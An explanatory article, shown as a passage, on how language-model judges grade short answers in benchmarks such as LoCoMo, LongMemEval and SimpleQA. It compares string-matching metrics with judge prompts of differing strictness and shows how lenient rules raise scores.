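# Small language models as judges of short-answer correctness: matching rules, binary labels, reliability and cost

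## Why a language model grades short answers

Researchers measure what language models know with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In many benchmarks the known answer, called the reference answer, is short, such as a date, a name or a number. The model being tested replies in free prose, so scoring it requires deciding whether each reply, called the candidate answer, means the same thing as the reference answer. Human graders do this well, but they are slow and expensive, and one benchmark run can produce thousands of replies. For years researchers relied on rules that compare strings of characters, but they have since moved much of the work to a second, usually cheaper, language model. This second model is called the judge, or sometimes the grader, matcher or verifier.

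In one dialogue from LoCoMo, a benchmark of memory for long conversations, Caroline tells her friend Melanie on 8 May 2023 that she went to a support group the day before. *Organize then Retrieve* (2026) reproduces part of this dialogue. Suppose we ask five systems "When did Caroline go to the support group?" and the reference answer is "7 May 2023". Three of them answer correctly, but none of the five repeats the reference word for word.

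### Three ways to compare strings

Before comparing two strings, the usual scoring scripts convert them to lowercase, strip punctuation, drop the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapse repeated spaces. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark, popularized two measures of this kind, and *BOS Summary* (2026) still uses both.

Exact match gives 1 if the tidied candidate is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Substring match, or "contains", gives 1 if the reference appears anywhere inside the candidate. Token-level F1 ignores word order and measures overlap. It treats each answer as a bag of tokens (here, words and numbers), counts the tokens that the two bags share, and combines two fractions:

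- precision P = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the candidate
- recall R = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the reference
- F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R), or 0 if nothing overlaps

The candidate "Caroline went to the group on 7 May 2023" has eight tokens, not counting "the". Three of them match the three tokens in the reference, so precision is 3/8, recall is 3/3, and F1 is 0.55. If a question has several reference answers, the candidate's highest score against any of them counts.

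| Candidate answer | In truth | Exact match | Substring match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 7, 2023 | correct | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Caroline went to the group on 7 May 2023 | correct | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| The day before 8 May 2023 | correct | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 8 May 2023 | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Some time after 7 May 2023 | wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

Exact match rejects all five. Substring match grades two of the five correctly, and one of the two answers it accepts is wrong. F1 handles the reordered date but scores both wrong answers higher than two of the correct ones, so no cutoff can separate correct from wrong.

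Published examples show the same failures. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) notes that "The early Polish state" and "Poland" have an F1 of zero, although both name the same ruler of Silesia. A wrong answer can also score well. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) gives the reference answer "Alice was born in March" and the candidate "Alice is born in July". Three of the five tokens match, so the F1 is 0.6, even though the candidate gets the only fact in question wrong. In an example from *Synthius-Mem* (Gadzhiev and Kislov, 2026), the reference is "Two cats and a dog" and the candidate is "I have a dog named Luna and two cats named Oliver and Bailey". The candidate is correct and more informative than the reference, but its F1 by the formula above is only 0.5.

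People also score poorly under these rules. *SQuAD* (2016) reports a human exact match of 77.0% when one person's answer is treated as the prediction and other people's as the references. The mismatches were mostly over inessential words. *Quasar* (2017) reports that its human testers lost marks for entering "0" where the reference was "zero".

Writing out the acceptable variants of a reference answer in advance helps, but the list can always grow. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) mentions "the FBI", "F.B.I." and "the Federal Bureau of Investigations (FBI)" as variants of "Federal Bureau of Investigation", and notes that hand-written patterns accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones.

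### How much string matching undercounts

Three studies from 2022 and 2023 measured the errors caused by matching answers to a reference. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) collected more than 23,000 human ratings of systems' answers to SQuAD questions that did not exactly match the reference. Raters considered 55% of these answers equivalent to the reference. Some equivalent answers shared no tokens with it, such as "50–140 cm" and "0.5–1.4 m". Some wrong answers shared most of their tokens with the reference. For example, "P is not equal to NP" scores 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different mathematical statement.

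The systems in that study mostly copied phrases out of a passage, which kept their wording close to the reference. Luke, one of the strongest, scored 89.8% by exact match and 96.8% by human judgment. Exact match underrates models that compose their own sentences by far more. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) had people check twelve systems' answers to 301 questions from a general-knowledge benchmark. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment when it saw no example answers. DPR, which extracts its answers from retrieved passages, went from 45.9% to 58.8% on the same questions.

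The undercount varied between systems, so it changed their ranking. Under human judgment, the best system by exact match fell behind a second InstructGPT setup, which had seen 64 example questions with their answers. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree (1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones), was only 0.23 between exact match and human judgment, and 0.37 between F1 and human judgment.

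Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 answers that people accepted but exact match rejected. Half had the same meaning as the reference answer but different wording. Another 21% answered questions with several possible answers, and 15% were more or less specific than the reference, for instance "1960" against "July 4, 1960". About 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers. A better comparison method can't be expected to recover those last cases, because the fault is in the benchmark.

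Substring match can accept wordy replies, but it still rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used it to score the chat models in EVOUNA, a dataset of human verdicts on the answers of five systems. On questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-4 scored 61.8% by substring match and 78.8% by human judgment. On trivia questions, it scored 82.1% and 90.2%. Substring match rejected "September 8, 2010" because the reference was "8 September 2010". It can also accept a reply that mentions the right name without answering the question. For example, a reply about Hemingway's friendship with F. Scott Fitzgerald passes as an answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*.

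Both 2023 studies also tried language models as judges. InstructGPT accepted about 70% of the correct answers that exact match had missed, but it also accepted 30 of 47 wrong answers whose statements had no support in any source. GPT-4 accepted nine of those 47. Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that nothing yet replaced human evaluation, which was fair given the models of the time. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favorable verdict with newer judges, and remarked that the method would have looked far less convincing two years earlier.

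### What the judge sees, and what it has to decide

The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, along with an instruction asking whether the candidate is correct. It outputs a binary label, such as yes or no, or CORRECT or WRONG. The script then divides the number of favorable labels by the number of questions. How the instruction defines "the same" when comparing the candidate with the reference strongly affects the result, and the wording varies from one benchmark to the next.

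The question belongs in the input because whether two answers are equivalent can depend on it. "Secondary school" is an acceptable substitute for "secondary school teachers" if the question asks what types of teachers are retiring, but not if it asks who is retiring. Bulian and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict their raters' verdicts. On SQuAD, adding the question to the two answers raised its accuracy modestly, from 89.3% to 90.7%. Adding the source passage as well lowered it to 89.5%, perhaps because most of a passage is irrelevant to the comparison.

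However, a judge cannot settle some candidates from the three texts alone. It can check "the day before 8 May 2023" with a little arithmetic, but "the day before she first talked to Melanie", though equally true, gives it no date to count back from unless it has the conversation. In a less clear case from Gadzhiev and Kislov, the question asked what setback Melanie faced in October 2023. Their system described a car accident on a family road trip, while the reference says that she got hurt and had to take a break from pottery. They count the answer as correct because both describe one event, but a judge could only guess that from the two strings.

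Deciding whether a candidate answer matches a reference is a different task from deciding whether it is correct. Chandak and colleagues define the difference using the set *A* of all correct answers to a question. An unaided judge sees only the question and the candidate, and must decide whether the candidate belongs to *A*. A reference-based judge also sees one known member of *A*, and must decide whether the candidate means the same as that member in the context of the question.

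For factual questions, comparing an answer with a reference is usually much easier than judging it unaided. To check Caroline's date without the reference, a judge would have to find the relevant remark in a long conversation. *Mem0* reports that conversations in the benchmark average about 26,000 tokens. With the reference, the judge only has to compare two dates. Similarly, reliable rule-based software can tell whether a mathematical expression equals a given numerical answer, but software that checks whether an arbitrary expression solves the problem is harder to build. Consistent with this, Chandak and colleagues found that matching agreed with human grading much more closely than unaided judging did.

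Matching an answer to a reference loses its advantage when a question has many unrelated correct answers. One counterexample is a request for a graph, meaning a set of points joined by lines, that contains a cycle. A judge can easily check a candidate directly by following the lines to see whether some route returns to its starting point without retracing a line. Matching the candidate to a reference graph means looking for a way to relabel the points of one so that its lines coincide with those of the other, and ten points allow more than 3.6 million relabelings. Even a correct comparison can give the wrong verdict. A triangle and a square both contain a cycle, but they are different graphs, so a judge with a triangle as its reference would reject the square.

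Ordinary benchmarks contain milder versions of this problem. The question "What is an example of a government monopoly in the United States?" has several good answers, but the reference list that Kamalloo and colleagues examined omitted one of them, the United States Postal Service. Reference-based judging therefore suits questions that have one correct answer, even if that answer can be worded in different ways.

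Grading against a reference also makes the verdict depend on the quality of the reference. One benchmark question asks for the largest ethnic group in Mexico and wrongly lists "K'iche" as the answer, so a judge that follows the reference will mark the correct answer, "Mestizos", wrong. Judges do not always follow the reference. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 accepted Bidhan Chandra Roy as the first chief minister of West Bengal although the reference named Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. They suspect that the model relied on its own knowledge and overlooked the reference, but they could not establish the cause.

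### Two kinds of error

A judge can mark a wrong answer correct (a false acceptance, or false positive) or a correct answer wrong (a false rejection, or false negative). The table shows how often each outcome occurred when GPT-3.5 judged the Google-question half of EVOUNA, as a percentage of all answers, using the human verdict as the ground truth.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
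| Answer is correct | 57.8 | 14.3 (false rejection) |
| Answer is wrong | 3.3 (false acceptance) | 24.5 |

Two rates summarize the table, one for each row. Sensitivity, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, is 57.8 ÷ (57.8 + 14.3), or 80%. Specificity, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, is 24.5 ÷ (24.5 + 3.3), or 88%. False acceptances make up only 3.3% of all answers, but 12% of the wrong ones.

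False acceptances raise a benchmark score and false rejections lower it, so the two errors partly cancel. This judge accepts 61.1% of the answers, although 72.1% are correct. A judge with equal numbers of each error would produce the right average even if it misjudged many individual answers, so a plausible score is weak evidence that a judge is good.

On the same answers, substring match had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%, so the language model was no better than this simple rule in 2023. Many of the model's errors came from Bing Chat's replies, which contained extra information and unusual formatting. Without those replies, the model's sensitivity rises to 86% and its specificity stays the same.

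GPT-3.5 was a large model for its day, and much smaller ones now do this work. Here, a small judge means either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with up to about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or a model from the cheapest tier of a commercial family. Developers usually don't publish parameter counts for these commercial models. Saparina and Lapata use an open-weight judge, the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. In preliminary tests, its accuracy differed by 1.4% on average from that of the 235-billion-parameter version. When the two disagreed, the smaller model was usually stricter, rejecting correct answers that were worded less obviously.

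## What the grading prompt accepts: dates, numbers, extra words and missing detail

If the reference answer is "7 May 2023", all commonly used grading prompts accept "May 7th, 2023". They differ, or give no clear instruction, on "May 2023", "last Sunday" and "8 May 2023".

### The "generous" prompt

Many papers that test systems on LoCoMo, the benchmark with Caroline and Melanie, share one judge prompt. Its best-known version belongs to Mem0, a system that saves facts from past conversations for a chatbot to use later. Chhikara and colleagues printed it in full in 2025. The prompt's sample question asks what the speaker got on a trip to Hawaii, and the reference answer, which the prompt calls "gold", is "A shell necklace". Four lenient rules follow:

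1. Topic: the candidate is correct "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer".
2. Length: the candidate "might be much longer" than the reference.
3. Relative dates: the candidate may use phrases like "last Tuesday" or "next month" if it refers to "the same date or time period".
4. Date format: "May 7th" and "7 May" count as the same date.

Some of these rules let the judge accept different wording when the required meaning stays the same, and others let it accept a candidate that means something else. The test is whether the candidate and the reference must both be true or both be false. The table applies this test to the date of Caroline's visit to the support group.

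| Relation to "7 May 2023" | Candidate answer | Does accepting it lower the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | May 7th, 2023 | No |
| More specific | The evening of 7 May 2023 | No, if the added detail is true |
| Less specific | May 2023 | Yes, unless the question asks only for the month |
| Incompatible | 8 May 2023 | Yes |
| Same topic only | She found the group powerful | Yes |

The rules on length and date format allow only differences that don't change the meaning of an answer. The rule on relative dates does the same if the judge can work out which date the phrase refers to. The topic rule allows differences that change the meaning, because a reply can touch on the topic of the reference and still be false or fail to answer the question.

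The topic rule appeared before Mem0 in *MemGPT* (2023), which describes another memory system for chatbots. Six worked examples there narrow the rule's meaning. The judge should accept "That cute necklace" and a rambling reply that lists a surfboard, a mug, the necklace and some coasters. It should reject a reply that mentions only the mug, a list without the necklace, and an admission of not remembering. In these examples, a reply had to mention the necklace to be on topic. The same appendix has a separate prompt for questions about documents, with no topic rule. That prompt accepts rephrased or more specific answers but also requires the supporting passage.

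Chhikara and colleagues adapted the conversational prompt, adding the rules about dates and removing all six examples. They kept the line "Now it's time for the real question", which used to follow the practice verdicts. The Mem0 prompt contains no example of a wrong answer and no condition for rejecting one. A judge that follows the wording closely could accept the mug, which *MemGPT* explicitly rejects.

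The prompt is widely used in this form. *D-Mem* (2026) reprints it under Mem0's name, *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) uses it to compare memory systems, and *MGMem* (2026) was still using it in November 2026. Some versions differ slightly. Mem0's version describes a gold answer that includes "the referenced topic", while *DimMem* (2026) has "the referenced user". *SimpleMem* (2026) applies the prompt to LongMemEval, a different benchmark with its own stricter instructions. It describes the prompt as strictly directing the judge toward "semantic and temporal consistency", which can mislead readers because the text still contains the topic rule.

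### Stricter instructions

*LongMemEval* (2024) tests how well chat assistants remember earlier sessions. Its general instruction to the judge is to answer yes if the response contains the correct answer, and no if it "only contains a subset of the information required by the answer". *EdgeMem* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a nearly identical prompt, taken from an earlier paper on memory systems, as its "strict judge" on LoCoMo. Its "lenient judge" uses the generous prompt. EdgeMem's own system scores 61.0 with the strict judge and 77.9 with the lenient one, although the judges differ in model as well as prompt. *HEAMS* (2026) uses the LongMemEval instructions, and *DeferMem* (2026) prints the generous and the strict wording together.

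The strict prompt is mainly strict about missing information. It has no rule against adding wrong information to a right answer, and, oddly, it also allows a response to pass if it contains "all the intermediate steps" to the reference answer. If a question asks how many days separated two events, a response that gives both dates correctly but subtracts them wrongly would fail under the opening instruction but pass under the rule about intermediate steps.

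Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, wrote guidelines for people grading trivia answers, then built judge prompts from them. Graders were asked to imagine they were teachers marking an exam. Under these guidelines, "December" is wrong if the reference is "December 20", but "December 20, in Paris" is right if the extra information is true and does not contradict the rest of the answer. Polite filler does not make an answer wrong.

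OpenAI's SimpleQA has the most detailed grading instructions of the group. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces this benchmark of 4,326 factual questions, each intended to have a single indisputable answer. Dates make up 32.8% of the answers and numbers 15.3%, so the rules for grading them affect almost half the benchmark. An answer is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. A third label, "not attempted", applies to answers that neither give the reference in full nor contradict it.

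A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google revised this grader in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). To find unclear instructions, they had the old grader mark each reply ten times with its randomness turned up, then read the replies on which its verdicts disagreed most. These typically involved approximate numbers, correct answers with extra remarks, or refusals phrased as a discussion of the question. The revision lengthened the prompt from 963 words to 1,124.

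### Dates

A change of date format is easy to handle. Mem0's prompt gives an example of one, SimpleQA's has a general clause, "Only semantic meaning matters", and the strict prompt accepts any response that is "equivalent" to the reference. None of the three covers an ambiguous date such as "5/7/2023", which is 7 May in American usage and 5 July in British usage.

Dates less precise than the reference are harder to grade. Under the guidelines of Thakur and colleagues, "May 2023" is wrong when the reference is "7 May 2023". It is also wrong under the strict prompt, because the month is only part of the required information. SimpleQA's grader requires only what the question asks for, even if the reference contains more. This works for SimpleQA because Wei and colleagues had their question writers ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". One question asks for the "day, month, and year"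 in which an album was certified gold, so a reply with only the month and year is clearly incomplete. Even so, Haas and colleagues found questions whose reference dates were more or less precise than the question required, and corrected them.

The question "When did Caroline go to the support group?" doesn't specify how exact the date must be. A biographer might need the day, while a friend making conversation might be happy with the month.

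Mem0's prompt uses the phrase "the same date or time period", which has two readings. Suppose the reference is a day in May 2023. On the narrow reading, the candidate must name the same stretch of time as the reference, so "May 2023" is wrong. On the broad reading, the candidate only has to name a period that includes the reference date, so "May 2023" is right. But "2023" and "the 2020s" are then right too, because the wording doesn't limit how long the period may be. Cui and colleagues describe their lenient judge as crediting replies "in the same time period", which leans toward the broad reading and could even cover a different day in the same month.

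An answer can fail the date rule and still pass the topic rule, because both rules only give grounds for accepting an answer. On the narrow reading, "8 May 2023" fails the date rule because it is off by a day, but it is on the same topic as "7 May 2023". A careful reader would probably let the specific rule for dates override the general rule for topics, but the prompt does not establish that order.

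A memory system that stores Caroline's remark unchanged may answer with a relative date, "yesterday", which the judge can match to 7 May only if it knows when she was speaking. Mem0's prompt does not include the date of the conversation, and the judge cannot easily guess it from context because a LoCoMo conversation can have as many as 32 sessions.

A judge without an anchor can sometimes use the calendar to reject an answer. Because 7 May 2023 was a Sunday, "last Tuesday" is wrong no matter when the speaker said it. "Last Sunday" might be right, but the judge can't confirm it. If the judge follows the instruction to be generous, it will probably accept "last Sunday" both from a system that had the visit in memory and from one that guessed the weekday.

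The simplest remedy is to keep relative dates out of the answers. Chhikara and colleagues instruct their system to convert relative dates to calendar dates, so if someone says in May 2022 that they visited India last year, the answer should be 2021. Cui and colleagues give their system a similar instruction. The alternative is to add the date of the relevant session to the judge's input.

For questions about time, *LongMemEval* accepts errors of one, such as 19 days when the answer is 18. This is defensible for days, since people disagree about whether to count both the first and the last. But the allowance also covers weeks and months, where the error can be very large. For example, "two months" is accepted when the correct answer is one month. The strict prompt that Cui and colleagues reproduce comes from the general instruction and does not include this allowance.

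### Numbers and units

Neither the generous prompt nor the strict one has a rule for rounding. Under the generous prompt's topic rule, almost any number could pass, since "three children" and "two children" are about the same thing. Under the strict prompt, the grade depends on whether the judge treats a rounded number as "equivalent".

Wei and colleagues do give a rule. A numerical answer must be "correct to the last significant figure in the gold answer". Significant figures are the digits that express how precise a number is. If the last one counts in steps of size *u*, a candidate *x* matches the reference *g* when it rounds to *g*:

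g − u/2 ≤ x < g + u/2

If a reference of "120k" citations is read as a count of tens of thousands, *u* is 10,000, so any answer from 115,000 up to just under 125,000 is correct. The prompt's examples fit this reading, with "115k" and "124k" marked correct and "113k" marked incorrect.

Another example in the same prompt breaks the rule. The reference for a person's height is "1.73 m", so a correct answer should lie between 1.725 and 1.735, but the prompt lists "1.75" as correct. The example is meant to show that the unit can be left out when the question already asks for meters. The wrong number looks like an oversight, but a judge that learns from examples may accept approximate answers because of it.

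Even when applied correctly, the rule makes the tolerance depend on how the reference is written. An answer can miss "120k" by 4% and pass. Another SimpleQA question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference is 8,282, and the original grader marked 8,333 incorrect, though it is off by only 0.6%. The grader also rejected a figure for visitors to Edinburgh Castle that was off by 46 people out of more than two million.

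Zeros at the end of a number also make grading harder, because they may or may not be significant. One question asks how many stars per hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify, and the reference is 200. One model's reply was three a minute, or 180 an hour. This is correct if 200 has one significant figure, since any number from 150 up to 250 rounds to it, but wrong if 200 has three. Haas and colleagues list this reply among the cases on which the old grader gave inconsistent verdicts.

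Their solution is to write the acceptable range into the reference answer, so that the judge only has to check whether a number falls between two others. They chose each range by the kind of quantity:

| Kind of quantity | Tolerance | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and inherently exact values | none | 89 |
| Medium-sized quantities, generally 51 to 10,000 | about 1% | 84 |
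| Large quantities, generally above 10,000 | about 5% | 12 |
| Codes, identifiers and faulty values | excluded from the scheme | 16 |

The reference answer for the UN Volunteers question became "8282 (acceptable range: anything between 8199 and 8365)", so 8,333 now counts as correct. The categories are guides, and the actual ranges vary. For example, an answer giving the length of a 105-kilometer cycle race can be off by 2 kilometers in either direction, or nearly 2%.

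Haas and colleagues also fixed the examples. The height now has a range of 1.72 to 1.74 meters, which rules out 1.75. The citation count has a range of 118,000 to 122,000, so "115k" and "124k", both correct in 2024, now fall outside it. Anyone comparing SimpleQA scores therefore needs to know which grader produced them. *MEMENTO* (November 2026) still uses the old wording.

A judge can accept an answer in different units without a special rule, because converting units preserves meaning. "173 cm" means the same as "1.73 m", and "5 feet 8 inches" is about 1.727 meters, which rounds to the reference and also falls inside the newer range. An answer can omit the unit only if the question names it. Wei and colleagues therefore used a language model to find questions that didn't specify units and sent them back to their writers.

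### Names and aliases

SimpleQA's grader accepts a misspelled name if it is clearly the same name, so "Hyoong Won Choong" is acceptable for "Hyung Won Chung". It also accepts "Michelle" as the name of Barack Obama's wife, because a reader can presume the surname. If a question asks for a "first and last name", as one in SimpleQA does, a first name alone is incomplete.

Thakur and colleagues are stricter about partial names. For a question about the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, they count "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" as underspecified and therefore wrong, because the reference has "Edward VI", "Mary I" and "Elizabeth I". The answer would probably pass under SimpleQA's rule, since the question names the dynasty and there was only one Tudor king called Edward. Neither verdict is clearly wrong, because an examiner may want the numerals while somebody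 testing factual knowledge may not care.

An alias may have no words in common with the reference answer. For example, Barack Obama's younger daughter, Natasha, is known as Sasha. SimpleQA's grader accepts a reply that gives her full name and adds that people call her Sasha, but that reply includes both names. If the reply were only "Malia and Natasha", the judge would have to know already that Natasha is Sasha. One of the prompts used by Thakur and colleagues tells the judge not to count a match that requires knowledge of the world.

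That is less harsh than it sounds, because the trivia questions in their study come with lists of acceptable references. The list for the cricketer Sunil Gavaskar includes "SM Gavaskar" and "Sunny gavaskar", and the list for the artist Peter Blake includes the misspelling "Peter Balke". With a good list, the judge needs little outside knowledge. LoCoMo and SimpleQA usually give a single reference, so the judge has to recognize alternative names by itself. Neither the generous prompt nor the strict one has a rule about names.

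### Extra words and extra facts

All of these prompts accept long replies, but they differ in what extra detail they accept. There are three cases to distinguish: true detail, false detail that is compatible with the reference, and detail that contradicts the reference.

Extra detail is always acceptable if it is true. In SimpleQA's example about a World Cup match, the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst", and a reply that also gives the minutes of his goals counts as correct.

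Grading prompts differ on whether to accept an answer that matches the reference but adds a false detail. Suppose a system answers that Caroline went to the support group on 7 May 2023 and that Melanie went with her. The date is right, but Melanie did not go, since she first heard about the visit the next day. Under Thakur and colleagues' guidelines for human graders, this answer is wrong because any extra information must be correct. To apply that rule, the grader has to check the claim about Melanie against another source or general knowledge, because the reference does not cover it.

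The judge prompts in the same study differ on this point. The longest repeats the human guideline, while a slightly shorter one instructs the judge to consider only the part that answers the question and "ignore any extra text". The same answer about Caroline is therefore wrong under the longest prompt and right under the shorter one, although both derive from the same guidelines.

SimpleQA's 2024 grader is ambiguous in a similar way. Its main condition is that nothing in the answer contradicts the reference, and the claim about Melanie meets it. But another clause permits hedging only if the response contains "no incorrect information", which is a stricter test. Haas and colleagues removed the ambiguity by grading only the direct answer and ignoring extra information and corrections to the question unless they contradict the reference. This covers, for example, a reply that correctly names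 Sri Prakasa as governor of Assam during a period in 1949 and then adds that he stayed in office until 1950.

Ignoring errors that are compatible with the reference answer is reasonable in a benchmark that measures whether a system can find one fact. It also limits the judge to questions the reference can settle. But in a benchmark meant to measure how often a system invents things, the same rule would lead researchers to undercount inventions.

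Contradicting the reference is more serious. If the question asks for the names of Obama's children, "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" contains both correct names and one invented child. SimpleQA's graders mark it incorrect. The strict prompt's test is whether the response "contains" the reference, so on a literal reading this answer passes, as it does under the topic rule. Substring match has the same weakness.

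*LongMemEval* makes an exception for facts that have changed. If a user has moved from one city to another, a response may mention both, as long as the updated answer is the required one. This is sensible for "You moved from Boston to Denver", but it is less clear how the judge should grade "Boston, Denver", which includes the current city without indicating which one is current.

### Several guesses and incomplete lists

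Expressing doubt is different from offering several answers. Under both SimpleQA graders, "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct because it gives the complete answer and the doubt doesn't contradict it.

The two versions differ in how they grade a reply that offers "Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia". The 2024 version marks it incorrect because some of the guesses contradict the reference. The revised version grades the reply's final choice, or marks the reply as not attempted if it never settles on one. This prevents a model from earning credit by listing possibilities until one is right. The generous and strict prompts have no rule about hedging, and both would accept the list of guesses under their acceptance tests.

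Later adaptations make the instructions either stricter or looser. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart of SimpleQA, adds a rule that speculation and partial explanations are incorrect. This rule conflicts with its examples of answers not attempted, which still include the uncommitted guesses about Obama's children. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) deliberately loosens the grader, accepting "2004, 2005" when the reference is 2004. It studies how models can trade precision for accuracy, so it needs a judge that accepts vague but true answers, and its scores measure something different from ordinary SimpleQA scores.

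The same adaptation accepts "Malia" as an answer to the question about both children. The standard SimpleQA graders mark it incorrect. That label fits slightly awkwardly, because the definition of incorrect requires an answer to contradict the reference, and "Malia" does that only if it is read as a complete list. If the reply names Malia and admits to not knowing the other child's name, the label becomes not attempted, so a partial answer gets a worse label when it doesn't admit the gap.

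Lists cause disagreement on LoCoMo. Cui and colleagues describe a question about the beer at a bar called McGee's, with the reference "stout, lager". One system answered "stout and light beers". They count this as wrong because the lager is missing, but a judge applying the topic rule would have good reason to accept it.

Even the strict rule leaves room for judgment about what belongs to an item. In another of their cases, the reference answer lists Sennheiser headphones, a Logitech mouse and a gaming desk. They count "headphones, mouse, and refurbished desk" as correct, although it omits both brand names. The brands seem inessential because the question was what gaming equipment John had bought or refurbished. But the prompt refers to information "required by the answer", and the reference answer includes the brands. SimpleQA's wording handles this case better because it ties completeness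 to what the question asks.

### Ten answers under three prompts

The next table applies the generous prompt from Mem0, the strict prompt from *EdgeMem* and the revised grader from *SimpleQA Verified* to ten candidate answers. The verdicts come from reading the wording literally, not from running a judge, and a real model might use common sense where the instructions are loose. "Unclear" means the wording supports more than one verdict or the judge lacks information it needs.

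| Reference answer | Candidate answer | Generous | Strict | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2023 | May 7th, 2023 | correct | correct | correct |
| 7 May 2023 | Last Sunday | unclear: no anchor date | unclear: no anchor date | unclear: no anchor date |
| 7 May 2023 | May 2023 | unclear: "time period" | wrong | unclear: question asks only "when" |
| 7 May 2023 | 8 May 2023 | unclear: right topic, wrong date | wrong | wrong |
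| 7 May 2023 | 7 May 2023, and Melanie went too | correct | correct | correct |
| Malia and Sasha | Malia | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Malia and Sasha | Malia, Sasha and Susan | correct | correct | wrong |
| Malia and Sasha | Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, not sure which | correct | correct | not attempted |
| Michelle Obama | Michelle | correct | unclear: is the surname required? | correct |
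| 8,282 (range 8,199 to 8,365 in SimpleQA Verified) | 8,333 | correct | wrong | correct |

The three prompts lead to the same definite verdict on only two of the ten answers: the reformatted date, and the right date with a false claim about Melanie. The human guidelines of Thakur and colleagues would reject the second.

The table also shows why "strict" and "lenient" describe a whole prompt poorly. *SimpleQA Verified* is more lenient than the strict prompt about 8,333 volunteers but less lenient about an invented third child. A system that gives short, incomplete answers loses the most credit under the strict prompt, while one that adds extra names or guesses loses the most under *SimpleQA Verified*. Two benchmarks with equally capable judges could therefore rank these systems in opposite orders.

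## How lenient rules change the scores

A prompt's wording shows which answers a judge may accept, but judges don't always follow it, and real systems may seldom give the answers on which prompts differ. In 2026, researchers measured the effect on scores by grading the same answers with two judges, planting wrong answers, regrading with fixed rules, and having people check every verdict. Their results conflict. The tests with planted answers and fixed rules showed that judges were too lenient, but the people checking verdicts found a judge that accepted almost no wrong answers and rejected hundreds of correct ones.

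### The same answers under two judges

Cui and colleagues ran their strict and lenient judges on answers from seven memory systems, their own EdgeMem and six published by other groups. They used the 1,540 LoCoMo questions that can be answered from the conversations and left out 446 whose premises the conversations don't support. Memory systems usually come with their own answering prompts, so some write longer replies than others. To remove that difference, Cui and colleagues gave what each system retrieved to the same answering model with the same prompt.

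| System | Strict score | Lenient score | Gain | Gain as a share of strict rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeMem | 61.01 | 77.86 | 16.85 | 43% |
| CompassMem | 58.70 | 77.01 | 18.31 | 44% |
| CAM | 54.94 | 75.26 | 20.32 | 45% |
| MemoryOS | 47.20 | 67.73 | 20.53 | 39% |
| MemGAS | 44.05 | 61.69 | 17.64 | 32% |
| A-Mem | 39.74 | 59.35 | 19.61 | 33% |
| SeCom | 38.12 | 52.99 | 14.87 | 24% |

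The lenient judge raised every score by 15 to 21 points and kept the systems in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. EdgeMem's lead over CompassMem shrank from 2.31 points to 0.85, or from about 36 questions to 13. At the bottom, A-Mem's lead over SeCom grew from 1.62 points to 6.36. The gaps changed because the lenient judge accepted over 40% of the top three systems' answers that the stricter judge had rejected, but only 24% of SeCom's (last column). One plausible reason is that a system with good retrieval often gets an answer nearly right, for instance by leaving one item out of a list, while a system with poor retrieval has less to say on the topic.

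Cui and colleagues also pooled 20,013 pairs of verdicts, each pair on the same answer. They report that the lenient judge upgraded 17.7% of the strict judge's rejections and downgraded 0.1%. The 17.7% fits the table much better as a share of all pairs, since the average gain there is 18 points and the share of rejections upgraded runs from 24% to 45%. On that reading, the lenient judge overturned about 3,500 rejections and about 20 acceptances.

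The difference in scores may come partly from the choice of model. The strict judge was GPT-4o, and the lenient judge was GPT-4o mini, which is smaller and cheaper. Isolating the prompt's effect would require running both prompts on the same model. In Saparina and Lapata's comparison of two Qwen3 judges, the smaller model was usually stricter. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o mini is also stricter than GPT-4o, but if it is, the generous prompt adds more than 18 points by itself. The near absence of downgrades suggests that the prompt matters most, because two models that differed only in skill would probably disagree in both directions more often.

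Cui and colleagues did not have people grade the 3,500 answers whose rejections were overturned, so the comparison also doesn't show which judge is right. The strict judge may have misread some correct answers, while others may contain only half the required information.

### Wrong answers that stay on topic

Giving the judge deliberately wrong answers tests for leniency more directly. For *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), Penfield Labs generated a wrong but on-topic answer to each of the same 1,540 questions, then graded the answers with GPT-4o mini and the judge prompts from published LoCoMo evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of these wrong answers.

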